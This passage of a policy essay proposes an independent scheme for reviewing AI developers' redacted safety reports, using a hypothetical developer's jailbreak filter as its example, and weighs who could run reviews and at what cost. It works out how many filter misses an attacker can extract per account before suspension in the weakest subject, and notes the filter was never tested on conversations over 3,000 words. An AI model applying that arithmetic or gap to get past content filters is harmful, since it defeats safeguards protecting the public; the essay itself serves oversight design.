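Where the full version describes the 3,000-word limit, the public summary has this note: "We have removed about 140 words on a serious weakness that we have not yet repaired. The repair is due on 15 March." Larkfield also publishes a hash of the removed paragraph.

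The reviewer then notices a problem that the public could not have found. All 2,000 test requests were in conversations shorter than 3,000 words, so the 98% detection rate doesn't apply to longer ones. The missing paragraph therefore does affect how readers should interpret the rate. The reviewer signs a statement that, until Larkfield completes the repair, the rate overstates the protection against one type of attack. Larkfield has to print the statement next to the rate.

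If the repair passes its outside test in March, Larkfield publishes the paragraph and a new detection rate that includes long conversations. If Larkfield misses the date, it must announce that the repair is overdue. The reviewer can also press the company privately. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious unresolved concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an oversight body such as the board, and in exceptional cases to the government.

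### A result that is hard to classify

Larkfield's average hides a large difference between subjects. The filter blocked 99.5% of requests in four subjects but only 92% in the fifth, which accounts for 32 of the 40 misses. Reasonable designers would disagree about whether to publish the fifth subject's name and score.

The weakness makes a real difference to an attacker. Since Larkfield suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, someone asking about the fifth subject could expect this many answers from each account:

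20 × 0.08 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.7

At the average miss rate of 2%, an attacker would get about 0.4 answers per account on average. An attacker who needed 30 answers would therefore use up about 17 accounts in the weak subject and about 74 at the average rate.

A designer who favoured openness would point out that the average misleads the public, and that experts in the fifth subject would want to know about the danger. A determined attacker could also find the weak subject by sacrificing some accounts. A more cautious designer would reply that such probing takes time and might alert Larkfield, while publishing the subject's name would spare every attacker the need to probe.

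The best compromise is probably to publish the range, 92% to 99.5%, and withhold the name of the lowest-scoring subject until its score improves. Readers would then know that one subject scores below the average. Some designers would withhold even the range, because attackers could learn from it that searching for the weak subject is worthwhile.

### Who could run the scheme

Kolt and colleagues want a government body that receives safety reports to be independent and able to secure, understand and act on them. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the technical skill, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says staff there have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. Representative Lori Trahan wants AI oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its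 AI rulebook private*, 2026).

An industry body is another candidate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating one, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, links the talks to an essay in which Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body would understand the technology, but its members would have an interest in letting one another hide things. Mitch and colleagues expect industry certification to be more lenient than a government regime, though it would burden companies less.

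Private evaluators such as METR have the most experience with this work, but they have political problems and little bargaining power. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. AI companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' sources say that both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish.

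Dividing the work would probably be best. A civilian agency could write the rules, keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign them to reports at random, and large developers could pay for the reviews through a common fee. An arbiter outside the agency would settle disputes over access and redactions. The list should include reviewers with different backgrounds and funders, so that an attack on one group would not discredit them all.

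The agency should also publish its rules. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the groups seeking the release argued that the government has "a fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models. That responsibility applies equally to how it decides what developers can keep secret.

### What it would cost in staff and delay

METR's test of part of Anthropic's monitoring system took one person three weeks. As a rough guess, reviewing a complete safeguard report might take three people three weeks, or nine person-weeks. If five developers each filed four major reports a year, the reviews would take 180 person-weeks a year, or about four full-time reviewers.

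In practice the scheme would need more reviewers. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If each of the five developers had its own team of three, the scheme would need 15 reviewers, many of them idle between reports. Designators, people to retest repairs, an arbiter and office staff might bring the total to 25. At $300,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million a year. That is a small staff compared with nuclear regulation. Charnock and colleagues note that the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

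Developers would also have to spend time marking passages, answering questions and checking drafts. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a single company liaison to reduce this work.

Delay could be a bigger problem than money. Anthropic finalised its 2025 pilot report on 26 October, 67 days after the 20 August cutoff for its evidence. Those 67 days included an internal review and a review by METR. If every release had to wait that long, developers would have a strong reason to oppose the scheme or to file as little as possible.

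A three-week review need not delay a release if the developer shares a draft while its final tests are still running. Late changes could go into an update within 14 days, as Delaney and colleagues propose for internal models. A release should wait if the reviewer finds that the missing text undermines the conclusion. Repairs should never have to wait, so a developer that finds a new jailbreak should be able to block it the same day and update the report afterwards.
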